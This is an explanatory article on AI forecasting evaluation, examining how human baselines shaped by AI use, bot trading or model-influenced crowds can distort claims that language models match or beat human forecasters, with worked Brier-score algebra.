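# When AI-influenced human forecasts are used to judge AI forecasters

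## What does it mean to say that AI forecasts as well as a human crowd?

AI forecasting means using language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to estimate how likely future events are. The model receives a question with a deadline and fixed rules for settling it, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates by mid-December, and returns a probability. Many developers build bots, automated systems that search the news, query one or more models and combine the answers. Researchers judge the resulting forecasts by comparing them with a human baseline, which is either human forecasts on the same questions or a market price that stands in for them.

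Comparisons between AI and a human crowd were easy to interpret when only people shaped the crowd's forecasts. Since late 2022, anyone has been able to ask a chatbot for its forecast before giving their own, and bots have joined forecasting contests and prediction markets. A human baseline is AI-influenced when AI assistance, AI traders or earlier model forecasts partly shaped the forecasts in it. Direct measurements of that influence are scarce, so it is hard to know whether a claim that "AI matches the crowd" compares AI with people forecasting independently of AI or with a crowd that AI has already influenced.

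### Scoring a forecast

The outcome of a single question seldom shows whether a probability forecast was good. Someone who gives 70% to an event that doesn't happen may still be an excellent forecaster, if the events they rate at 70% happen about seven times in ten. So researchers score many questions together, usually with the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

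In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) scored people and language models on questions including whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 before 1 January 2024, which it did. Lower scores are better. The median human forecast was about 50%, which scores (0.50 − 1)² = 0.25. The models' median was about 64%, which scores (0.64 − 1)² = 0.13. If Bitcoin had not reached $40,000, the people would still have scored 0.25 and the models 0.41. Anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% to everything, so a forecaster with any knowledge should beat that score. Squaring the error penalizes confident misses heavily, so a 95% forecast of something that never happens scores 0.90.

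In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, the group behind the ForecastBench benchmark, began restating these scores as a "Brier Index", on which coin-flip guessing earns 50% and perfect foresight earns 100%. The forecasting company Good Judgment noted in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the conversion doesn't change any rankings.

Crowd forecasts are averaged because the average is normally better than most of the members' forecasts. Suppose two people give 40% and 80% to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.20. Their average forecast, 60%, has a squared error of 0.16. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts. The squared error of an average forecast always equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. The person who said 80% still beat the average on this question, but different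 people get lucky on different questions, so few stay ahead of the average over many questions.

Schoenegger and colleagues say the wisdom-of-crowds effect rests on independent, unbiased judgements whose errors cancel, although they also cite work in which crowds did well with correlated judgements. Ten people who all consult the same chatbot may make similar mistakes, in which case averaging their forecasts would cancel less error than averaging ten independent ones.

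It also makes a large difference whether an AI is compared with one person or with a crowd. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* gives an example from outside forecasting proper. Current language models beat the vast majority of individual experts at the task, but the median of the experts' answers beat the models. A reader raised the same issue when the Forecasting Research Institute published *How well can large language models predict the future*, objecting that it had compared a single model's forecast with the median of a group of superforecasters.

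### Three kinds of human baseline

Superforecasters are people selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, and a panel of them is supposed to represent roughly the best that people can do. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Metaculus, a website where users forecast public events, picks a similar panel of "Pro forecasters" for their track record and clear reasoning.

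A public survey represents the judgement of ordinary people, who are not selected for skill. ForecastBench has both a superforecaster panel and a general public panel, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the benchmark's results.

The remaining kind of crowd is found in prediction markets and on forecasting platforms. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 63 cents is read as a probability of 63%. Forecasters on Metaculus don't bet money against each other. The site publishes the median of their forecasts, with more weight on recent ones, as the Community Prediction. Both the market price and the Community Prediction summarize what interested and motivated people collectively know at that moment. These people chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of the public, and some of their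 accuracy comes from updating their forecasts as news arrives.

In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (2024), FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, says an AI is at human level if it consistently matches the crowd forecast on a high-quality platform, over a large enough number of randomly selected questions. One commenter thought this standard unfairly hard, since such crowds routinely outperform nearly any individual.

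Whether AI forecasts as well as humans depends on which humans it is compared with. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that on 464 Metaculus questions, the best models appeared to outperform the human crowd but still did significantly worse than the experts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a round-up of eleven analyses, places bots ahead of the public, about level with active forecasters and behind the best ones. The gap between AI and the best forecasters has since narrowed. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported that the Metaculus Pros were ahead of the best bots, but not by a significant margin.

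### Twelve models and 925 people

*Wisdom of the silicon crowd* was among the first papers to report that language models had matched a human crowd at forecasting real future events. Its models are long obsolete, but it is still a good example of what such a claim involves.

Schoenegger and colleagues took 31 yes-or-no questions from a public Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024, on subjects from the war in Gaza to the Booker Prize. They put each question to 12 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, three times each within 48 hours of its opening. They then compared the median of the models' answers with the median human forecast from about the same time. The figure of 925 people counts everyone who made at least one forecast during the tournament, and the number of people behind each median varied.

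The models' median averaged 0.20 and the human median 0.19. The models did significantly better than constant 50% guessing, and the preregistered test found no significant difference between them and the people (p = 0.85). That is weaker than a finding of equality, as the authors knew, so they added a test that they had not preregistered. It asked whether the two crowds lay within 0.081 of each other, and they did. The authors concede that this margin is wide. How wide is easy to see from their own numbers: the human crowd was only 0.06 better than someone who answers 50% every time, so the margin for calling two forecasters equal exceeded the whole measured advantage of the crowd over ignorance. FutureSearch raised the same objection to the margin, and pointed out that nine of the 12 models had no internet access. (It also declared an interest: if simple systems could forecast at superhuman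 level, much of its own work would be obsolete.)

With 31 questions, one bad miss matters a good deal. The preprint by Schoenegger and colleagues lists the score on every question, and lower is better. On whether the US Supreme Court would decide before New Year if it would hear a case about presidential immunity, the human median scored 0.77 and the models 0.09. Without that question, the averages are about 0.17 for the people and 0.20 for the models. This doesn't make the result wrong, but the data fit a modest human lead about as well as they fit a tie. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI predict the future*, published by one co-author's business school, nevertheless says that combined AI predictions can reach accuracy on par with human forecasters.

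The human participants could have used several of the same models when making their own forecasts. ChatGPT had been public for almost a year when the tournament opened, and one of the 31 questions asked whether OpenAI would report at least 99% uptime for it that December. The researchers queried all 12 models through web pages and deliberately chose ones that were publicly available and easy to access.

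Neither the journal article nor the preprint with its appendix describes any restriction on the human forecasters' use of AI or records whether they used it. The human forecasts came from a Metaculus tournament that anyone could join, answering as many questions as they liked. The researchers could not control when Metaculus showed participants the crowd's median, and they collected their data before it was shown for 15 of the 31 questions and afterwards for the rest. Participants could therefore have used AI, but how much they did is unknown. A reasonable guess is that it mattered little in 2023, because GPT-4 had failed to do significantly better than 50% guessing in an earlier tournament, so a serious forecaster had little reason to defer to it. But this is uncertain, and a chatbot can also influence a forecast by summarising the news, without giving a probability.

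Researchers in neighbouring fields do address AI use by human participants. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering questions with and without a chatbot, had participants tick a box promising not to use outside tools such as ChatGPT in the unaided part, and warned them that doing so would ruin the study. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities, barred its 36 human participants from using AI tools, including search engines and chatbots. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to describe what resources their human participants could use. Forecasting is a harder case than a fixed test because a ban on searching would also cut forecasters off from the news, making their forecasts a poor measure of human ability.

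### Influence in two directions

In a second study on the same 31 questions, Schoenegger and colleagues deliberately let the human crowd influence the AI. They asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 for forecasts, then told them the human median and invited them to revise. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Both models tended to make larger revisions when their first forecasts were further from the human median (the correlations were 0.88 and 0.87). These revisions may partly reflect compliance rather than judgement, as the researchers acknowledge, because the prompt also told the models that single forecasters rarely beat crowd medians. A plain average of the model's first forecast and the human median scored about 0.12, better than the models' own revisions.

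Human forecasts can also influence an AI's forecasts without anyone arranging it. A model may copy a crowd forecast that appears in its training data or search results, which makes comparing the model with the crowd circular. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls this piggybacking. In *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking*, Metaculus explained that it puts questions to bots before it reveals the Community Prediction, so that they cannot copy it.

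Piggybacking occurs when the human forecast influences the AI forecast, whereas a baseline is AI-influenced when the AI model influences the human forecast. The precaution against piggybacking does not prevent this second problem. News and past data also influence both forecasts, but that is harmless because both the humans and the AI are supposed to use the evidence.

If human forecasters consult the AI being tested, it produces one forecast and influences the other, so its skill and errors affect both scores. The difference between the scores then no longer measures the difference between AI and people forecasting on their own. The same problem arises if people consult another model that makes similar errors, such as an older version or a competitor's model. If they use a very different AI tool, the human baseline is still AI-influenced but shares fewer errors with the tested model. Whether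 this influence makes the tested AI look better or worse than it is depends on how much weight people give to the AI they consult and how its errors relate to their own.

The influence can arrive by several routes:

- A forecaster asks a chatbot for facts, arguments or a number before submitting a forecast.
- A survey respondent pastes the question into a chatbot and hands in its answer.
- A platform counts bots' forecasts in the aggregate that it presents as the crowd's.
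- A bot trades in a prediction market and moves the price.
- Someone publishes a model's forecasts, and people read them before making their own.

Public evidence shows that AI forecasts can enter some of these baselines, but not how much they do. According to the Hindustan Times, FutureSearch bets on Kalshi, a prediction market, wherever its AI's forecasts suggest the price is wrong, using a portfolio that began at $100,000. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives the forecasts and reasoning of three AI companies on the same page as forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard from the summer's Metaculus Cup on which bots ranked first, fourth and fifth among the human entrants. However, sharing a leaderboard doesn't mean that the bots' forecasts were combined with the humans'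 in an aggregate, and a portfolio of FutureSearch's size may or may not move a price.

### Three questions under one headline

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance. A claim like this could answer any of three questions. Each question requires a different baseline, and an AI can match one baseline while falling short of another.

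Most readers probably take the headline to mean that AI forecasts better than unaided people. Testing that requires forecasts from people who used no AI. An AI-influenced baseline can't answer the question, however many people contributed to it. Older human forecasts are less likely to have been influenced by AI, but as Good Judgment argued in *Not So Fast*, comparing AI with them has another weakness, because the human forecasts are a snapshot from 2024 while the AI systems keep improving.

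A ministry choosing between a panel of forecasters and a subscription to a bot should ask whether AI is better than people as they now work. The people on the panel will use whatever tools they like, so the right baseline is forecasters who can use AI. Good Judgment, which sells the work of such a panel, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* for combining superforecasters with AI rather than relying on either alone. The first study in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* comes closest to answering the ministry's question, for people as they worked at the end of 2023. Treating it as a comparison with unaided people means assuming that the forecasters didn't use AI, which nobody checked.

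An AI can match the crowd perfectly by copying it, so equal accuracy doesn't show that the AI adds to what the crowd already knows. An AI that scores worse than the crowd can still be useful. Suppose two events both happen. The crowd gave them 60% and 90%, a Brier score of 0.085, and the AI gave 90% and 50%, a worse 0.13. The average of the two forecasts scores 0.076, better than either, because the AI was confident about the first event, where the crowd was hesitant. To test for this, researchers have to give the AI the crowd's forecast and see whether it improves on it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* proposes that ambitious benchmarks should measure this improvement, and notes that human forecasters, who can usually see the crowd's forecast too, have the same incentive to beat it.

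The 0.12 that Schoenegger and colleagues obtained by averaging does not establish such an edge, because they compared it with the models' revised forecasts and not with the human median alone. In *The copier line*, the pseudonymous forum writer Dominus (2026) compared forecasters on ForecastBench with the market price they receive along with each question. As of 11 August 2026, he found 442 forecasters that scored worse than that price, and none that beat it once he allowed for the number of forecasters tested.

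## How much do human forecasters use AI, and how does it change their forecasts?

In experiments, access to a chatbot has improved some people's forecasts and worsened others', depending on the chatbot and how they used it. Outside experiments, people in the forecasting business describe using AI as normal, but there seems to be no published figure for how many tournament forecasters do it.

### A randomised experiment with 991 people

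*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether talking to a chatbot makes people better forecasters. On 21 November 2023, the researchers recruited 1,152 people on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant earned $5, and three drawn from among the most accurate won $100 each. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or ignored their chatbot, which left 991.

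Everyone forecast the same six numbers for the end of December: a US transport share index, the dollar's price in roubles, the number of migrants crossing the Mediterranean to Europe, the number of commercial flights in operation, the number of AI papers posted to a preprint server that month, and the Bitcoin network's hash rate, which measures its computing power. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three chatbots:

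- The "superforecasting" assistant was GPT-4-Turbo, a two-week-old OpenAI model. Its instructions told it to start from how often similar things had happened, adjust for the current situation, weigh the arguments for and against, and give a number with a range.
- The "noisy" assistant was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often such things usually happen.
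- The control group's chatbot was DaVinci-003, a much weaker model with instructions to give no forecasts at all.

Neither of the GPT-4-Turbo assistants could search the internet. Participants had to exchange at least one message with their chatbot and could then use it as much or as little as they liked.

The researchers measured error as the distance between a forecast and the true value. They trimmed the most extreme errors and rescaled the rest so that they could average questions about flights and share prices together. They had planned to trim only the control group's errors, but on some questions a few extreme forecasts made the groups differ by up to a factor of a thousand. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.64 with the noisy assistant, which was intended to be bad. People quote these results as improvements of 24% and 28%.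 The difference between the two assistants wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.39).

The control group had a chatbot too, so these percentages do not compare aided with unaided forecasters. Schoenegger and colleagues wanted every group to put in similar effort, and they thought the control group's weak model gave people little advantage. They say their data can't rule out that the assistants made people's forecasts worse than they would have been with no chatbot, although they consider this unlikely.

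### The Bitcoin question

One question, on the Bitcoin hash rate, had a large effect on the results. The median forecast in the noisy assistant's group was five orders of magnitude higher than in the other two groups, and much closer to the truth. Some people in the other groups may have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin in dollars, a mistake that was less than half as common in the noisy group. The researchers say they are unsure what happened. When they asked the superforecasting assistant directly, its answer was only 49% too low, so people can't all have simply copied their assistant.

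Without this question, the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the noisy assistant by 29%, and the difference between them became significant (p = 0.024). This fits the expectation that better advice helps more. But Schoenegger and colleagues decided to drop the question after seeing the data, so the 41% figure should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

| Lower is better | Average individual error, six questions | Same, without Bitcoin | Error based on medians, six questions | Same, without Bitcoin |
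|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Superforecasting assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Noisy assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The noisy assistant improved individuals' forecasts whether or not the Bitcoin question was counted, which is surprising because its own forecasts were so poor. When the researchers asked it directly, it overestimated all six numbers, by between 13% and 471%, and did worse than the other assistant every time. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model makes people think more carefully, even if the model's own numbers are poor. A simpler explanation is that almost any capable model will steer people away from absurd answers, which are possible on these questions because people can enter any number. That kind of help would matter less on yes-or-no questions, where forecasts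 must fall between 0% and 100%.

On either explanation, an AI's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it helps the people who use it. A model that forecasts badly could still make a human baseline more accurate.

### Weaker forecasters and the crowd

Studies of consultants, call-centre staff and programmers have found that AI helps the weakest workers most. Schoenegger and colleagues expected the same of forecasters, but both assistants helped the more and less skilled halves of the sample about equally. Their measure of skill was crude. They used three short questions and how well people guessed the other participants' answers. One question asked whether an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more would happen anywhere in the world before the end of the year. The researchers say that this measure can't identify consistently excellent forecasters, so we can't infer anything from the result about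 superforecasters or Metaculus Pros.

The researchers also expected the assistants to damage the wisdom of the crowd by making forecasts less independent, so they compared the groups' median forecasts. Over all six questions, the noisy assistant's group did best and the superforecasting assistant's group did about as well as the control group. Without the Bitcoin question, the noisy assistant's group did worst. The researchers concluded that the assistants don't consistently harm the crowd's forecasts, and stayed "largely agnostic" beyond that.

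In the columns without Bitcoin, the noisy assistant cut the average individual's error from 0.67 to 0.47 but raised the error based on medians from 0.15 to 0.28, a difference that matters for human baselines. A likely reason is that wild guesses raise the average error a lot but barely affect a median. If the assistant stopped people from making wild guesses but pushed everyone's forecasts in the same wrong direction, the average individual's error would fall and the error based on medians would rise. This explanation is tentative because it was formed after the fact from only five questions.

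The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the study is good evidence that using GPT-4-Turbo instead of the weaker chatbot improved forecasts on these questions. The 991 participants make the estimate precise for the six questions but don't make the questions more representative, and removing one question changed which assistant looked better. Schoenegger and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2025, but the data come from a single day in 2023. The participants were paid volunteers who forecast quantities in one sitting, with a chatbot that couldn't read the news. Tournament forecasters mostly estimate probabilities, revise them for weeks or months, and now have far better models that can search the web.

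### Newer experiments

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 78 adults in Berkeley, California, answered questions from the prediction market Polymarket that settled between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked in teams of three, but each person gave their own probability forecast. Twelve teams had no AI, and 14 could use one of four models, which ranged from a small version of Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro.

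The people without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147 (Ming multiplies the scores by 100). Ming sorted the people with AI into three groups according to how they had worked:

- The 24 people who adopted the model's answer with little reasoning of their own scored 0.104.
- The nine who used the model to check a guess they had already made scored 0.317, which is worse than answering 50% to everything.
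- The nine who reasoned back and forth with the model scored 0.038, close to the market's 0.035.

The people with AI averaged about 0.136 overall, hardly better than the people without it. Reporting only this average would suggest that AI made little difference, even though it may have helped some people a lot and badly misled others.

There are good reasons not to rely on these numbers. Ming assigned the styles afterwards, and the people who reasoned with the model also scored higher on tests of curiosity and intellectual humility, so the style may not have caused the accuracy. Two of the groups have nine people each. Ming excluded one participant for a Brier score below zero, which is impossible for an average of squares and suggests a mistake in the data processing. The people who supposedly adopted the model's answer did worse than the weakest of the four models (0.071), so they can't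 have copied the answer faithfully. Ming also doesn't say whether participants could look up the Polymarket price, and anyone who copied it would have done about as well as the best group.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, found that adding human judgement to AI forecasts often lowered accuracy. They asked people and language models which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money, while the campaigns were still running. The people and models all worked from the same anonymised summaries of about 500 words. Each model compared every pair of projects, 346 managers divided the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30.

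The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the final ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, the best investor 0.45 and the managers' combined ranking 0.19. Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's scored 0.67, lower than Gemini alone. Larger combinations of people and models also scored lower than Gemini. Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap", in which adding people's judgement to a much better model's mostly adds error. Thirty projects are too few to distinguish 0.67 from 0.74 with confidence, but the pattern held for every person-model pairing they tried.

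Combining the best investor with Gemini raised the investor's score from 0.45 to 0.67, although Gemini scored higher alone. If investors like this one served as a human baseline and used Gemini without disclosing it, the baseline could become much stronger.

However, nobody in the study saw a model's answer before giving their own. Csaszar and colleagues combined the rankings afterwards, and they note that people who work with a model while forecasting might do better or worse. They cite an experiment in which using a language model changed how people thought about strategic decisions without necessarily improving their predictions. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment on retail demand in which AI alone did best at short-term forecasts in uncertain conditions, and human input helped with long-term forecasts in stable conditions.

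### Looking up facts and adopting a probability

A forecaster can ask a chatbot for the latest inflation figures, or for the probability that the central bank will raise interest rates. If the chatbot only supplies correct figures, the forecaster is better informed but still has to judge what they mean. The human baseline gets stronger, and its remaining errors are mostly human ones. If the forecaster adopts the chatbot's probability, the baseline also includes the chatbot's errors.

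The AI weight, w, measures how far someone has adopted the AI's number:

final forecast = (1 − w) × own forecast + w × AI forecast

Suppose the forecaster's own estimate is 40% and the AI's is 70%. With w = 0 the final forecast stays at 40%, with w = 0.5 it becomes 55%, and with w = 1 the forecaster copies the AI's 70%. Research help doesn't fit this formula well, because it changes the forecaster's own estimate before any averaging.

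In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants made a forecast about a city's affairs, saw numerical advice and then forecast again. When the advice came from two AI sources, participants gave an estimated weight of about one third to their own first forecast and about two thirds to the AIs. That is a lot of influence, but the experiment put the advice on the screen. When people had to take an extra step to get it, some didn't try, and others tried and failed.

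AI's weight in a crowd's forecast depends on how many people consult an AI and how much weight they give it. If 30% of forecasters consult the same model and each gives it a weight of two thirds, the model's weight in the crowd's average forecast is 0.2. The median could move much less, because most of the forecasters haven't changed their forecasts.

None of these experiments cleanly separates the benefit of an AI's research from the benefit of its numbers. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, the control group's chatbot was forbidden to forecast, but it was also a much weaker model. Ming gave another 30 people a chatbot that asked questions and withheld answers. The participants who Ming judged would have copied the chatbot's answers scored 0.149, about the same as people with no AI, compared with 0.104 for those who could get an answer. This suggests that the gain came from the model's answers,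 but this chatbot also ran on a weaker model than most of the others. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give two groups the same model and forbid it to state a forecast to one of them.

### What forecasters say about their own use

Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes in Telling the Future (2026) that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. He says that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. To answer a question in a Metaculus tournament, for example, one of Preseen's agents read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, which few human forecasters could do themselves.

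Metaculus staff write that human forecasters, including Pros, use language models. They cite the 24% to 28% improvement in *AI-Augmented Predictions* as a sign that the best human performance is rising. The experiment is weak evidence for this, since it tested people on Prolific with a model from 2023, though the claim may well be true. Good Judgment says it has been building AI into its work, "from question generation to report writing", and that it always keeps humans in the loop for clients.

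These people are in a position to know, although de Neufville and Good Judgment have commercial reasons to present AI, or the combination of AI and people, as useful. None of them gives a rate of AI use. De Neufville and Good Judgment describe using AI for research, analysis and writing, and don't mention forecasters adopting a model's probability. Their statements aren't evidence either way on whether the best forecasters copy AI.

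### A search for AI influence on Metaculus

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for AI influence in the forecasts themselves, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the last Community Prediction before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023 to see whether the prediction had moved towards the forecasts that three language models later gave.

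The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts (the correlation was 0.20). But a crowd and a model that are both good at forecasting should agree more over time anyway, because news brings the crowd closer to the truth. Once Spiro took the eventual outcome into account, the crowd had moved only 2.3% of the distance towards the models' forecasts (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 7.3%), which was not significantly different from zero. If the true effect were 2.3%, a study of this size would have detected it only about 23% of the time.

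A bigger problem is that Spiro compared the forecasts about two months after ChatGPT appeared, before OpenAI had released GPT-4. The models in the study, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, didn't exist yet, so no forecaster could have consulted them. The result fits the view that AI had little influence on Metaculus in early 2023, but it provides almost no evidence about the crowds of 2025 or 2026. Spiro also points out that the Community Prediction is a median, so a minority of forecasters could copy an AI without moving it noticeably.

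### Measured use among paid survey respondents

Researchers have measured AI use more directly among paid survey participants, the kind of people who might make up a public panel. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy and recorded their typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. The participants came from two websites for paid online tasks. Under 10% of those on Prolific appeared to have used a language model, compared with more than 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A 2023 study estimated 33% to 46% for Mechanical Turk workers, but it used a different task and different methods, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

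Xu and Malkin counted anyone they suspected of using AI for at least one open-ended answer, even if only to tidy up the grammar. They had no independent record of who had used AI, so they couldn't confirm their suspicions. When they asked 50 people on Prolific not to use it, they found no suspected cases. That is encouraging, but the rate on Prolific was already so low that the request can't have changed much.

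*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed the researchers instead. Of 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 said they had seen AI-generated responses. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, who may have run more studies or be better at spotting AI text. Both figures are shares of researchers, so they don't measure how many answers came from AI.

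The Kickstarter study involved an actual prediction task. Csaszar and colleagues told the managers, also recruited on Prolific, not to use AI, and hid text in the project descriptions that would lead a chatbot to use telltale words. They excluded 22 of 368 people (6%) for suspected AI use, pasting, implausibly fast typing or inattention, so they caught at most 6% using AI. This is in line with Xu and Malkin's result for Prolific.

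These rates may not apply to forecasting surveys, where AI use could be higher or lower. All of these researchers looked for AI mainly in written answers, and a forecasting survey may ask only for a number. Someone who copies 65% from a chatbot on their phone leaves no pasted text or suspicious prose, so researchers could easily miss it. But a respondent who just wants to finish quickly can make up a number faster than they can ask a chatbot for one.

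## Does an AI-influenced baseline make AI look better or worse?

An AI-influenced baseline can make AI look either better or worse. The tested AI's own score doesn't depend on the baseline, so the comparison changes only if AI has changed the human forecasts. The tested AI looks worse than it would against unaided people if AI improved those forecasts, and better if AI made them worse. In the simplest case, a short formula gives the size and direction of the effect.

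### A crowd that partly adopts the AI's forecast

Suppose that on each question a crowd without AI would forecast h, the AI being tested forecasts a, and the crowd gives the AI's number the same weight w every time. The AI-influenced baseline is then

b = (1 − w)h + wa

If y is the outcome (1 or 0), the baseline's error is a weighted average of the other two errors:

b − y = (1 − w)(h − y) + w(a − y)

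Squaring the right-hand side produces a term with the product of the two errors, 2(h − y)(a − y). Twice the product of two numbers equals the sum of their squares minus the square of their difference. Here the difference is a − h, because the outcome cancels. Substituting this and collecting terms gives

(b − y)² = (1 − w)(h − y)² + w(a − y)² − w(1 − w)(a − h)²

This is a special case of the ambiguity decomposition, which Krogh and Vedelsby derived for any number of predictors in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1995). Disagreement among forecasters lowers the error of their average, and the decomposition extends this rule to unequal weights. Krogh and Vedelsby wrote about combining neural networks, and noted that a million identical networks hold no more information than one, but the algebra applies to any forecasts. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition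 for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) has a line-by-line proof.

Now average over all the questions. Let H, A and B be the mean Brier scores of the unaided crowd, the AI and the AI-influenced baseline, and let D be the mean of (a − h)². Then

B = (1 − w)H + wA − w(1 − w)D

and subtracting both sides from A gives

A − B = (1 − w)[(A − H) + wD]

Researchers measure A − B, but most readers want to know A − H, the gap between the AI and unaided people. In both cases, a positive gap means that the AI is behind. The factor (1 − w) shrinks the measured gap towards zero, whoever is ahead. The term wD is never negative, so it can only make the AI look worse. It appears because the baseline averages two forecasts, which cancels some of their errors, while the AI's forecast is scored on its own.

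### Three cases

Let w = 0.5 and D = 0.02, which means that the AI and the unaided crowd typically differ by about 14 percentage points.

- If the AI scores 0.10 and unaided people 0.08, the AI's real deficit is 0.020. The measured deficit is 0.5 × (0.020 + 0.010) = 0.015, which flatters the AI.
- If the AI scores 0.08 and unaided people 0.10, its real lead is 0.020 but its measured lead is only 0.005. The baseline masks most of the AI's advantage.
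- If both score 0.09, the AI looks 0.005 worse although it is equally accurate.

The AI-influenced baseline scores 0.085 in all three cases. If the AI's real lead over unaided people, H − A, is smaller than wD (0.010 here), the AI appears to be behind. In this model, an AI that is really behind unaided people also appears to be behind, or level if people copy it outright.

The table gives the measured gap for other weights, with D still at 0.02.

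| AI weight (w) | AI really 0.020 worse | AI really equal | AI really 0.020 better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 worse | equal | 0.020 better |
| 0.2 | 0.019 worse | 0.003 worse | 0.013 better |
| 0.5 | 0.015 worse | 0.005 worse | 0.005 better |
| 0.8 | 0.007 worse | 0.003 worse | 0.001 better |
| 1 | equal | equal | equal |

A modest AI weight, such as w = 0.2, makes a real deficit look only 4% smaller but a real lead look 36% smaller.

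Adopting a worse forecaster's numbers harms the baseline only if A − H is greater than (1 − w)D. Suppose the AI is 0.020 worse than people but disagrees with them enough that D is 0.04. At w = 0.2, the measured deficit is 0.8 × (0.020 + 0.008) = 0.022, slightly larger than the real one, because the crowd gains more from the AI's different errors than it loses from the AI's lower accuracy.

If an AI ties with an AI-influenced baseline and w is below 1, the formula implies that the AI is ahead of unaided people by wD. This suggests that some parity claims understate AI performance, but the inference depends on all of the simple model's assumptions. At w = 1, a tie is uninformative because the baseline is the AI's own forecasts.

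### When individuals improve and the crowd gets worse

In the formula, h is the forecast of a whole crowd. Its members' errors have already partly cancelled, but errors they take from a shared AI don't cancel.

To see how much this matters, define a person's error as the distance between their forecast and the best probability anyone could have given on the available evidence. Suppose that N people have errors with an average of zero and a variance of s², and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The variance of the sum of their errors is Ns² from the individual errors plus N(N − 1)rs² from the pairs. Dividing by N² gives the error variance of their average forecast:

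s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

Adding people shrinks the second term but not the first. With 50 people, s² = 0.04 and r = 0.2, the crowd's error variance is 0.0086. If r rises to 0.6, the variance becomes 0.0243, almost three times as large. The crowd's expected Brier score rises by the same 0.0157, because the unavoidable part of the score, which comes from not knowing the outcome, doesn't change.

AI advice should also make individuals more accurate. But if it halves s² to 0.02 while raising r to 0.6, the crowd's error variance is still 0.0122, worse than the original 0.0086. With r at 0.6, individual error variance would have to fall by nearly two thirds from its original level for the crowd to match its original accuracy. Recruiting more people wouldn't help much. A thousand aided forecasters would have an error variance of 0.0120, still higher than the 0.0112 of ten unaided ones.

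These numbers would arise if each of the 50 people gave half the weight to one AI that is exactly as accurate as any one of them and whose errors are unrelated to theirs. s² would then fall from 0.04 to 0.02, and r would rise from 0.2 to 0.6. Each person improves by averaging their forecast with an equally good one, but the crowd gets worse because half its weight now goes to a single forecaster no better than its own members. The mixing formula gives the same increase in the baseline's error. At w = 0.2, the AI would have improved the crowd, from 0.0086 to 0.0071. It makes the crowd worse only when w exceeds about 0.36.

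So an AI-influenced crowd can forecast worse even if every member forecasts better, which makes the tested AI look better than it is. In the chatbot experiment with 991 people, this pattern appeared with the noisy assistant once the researchers left out the Bitcoin question, though five questions are too few to establish it.

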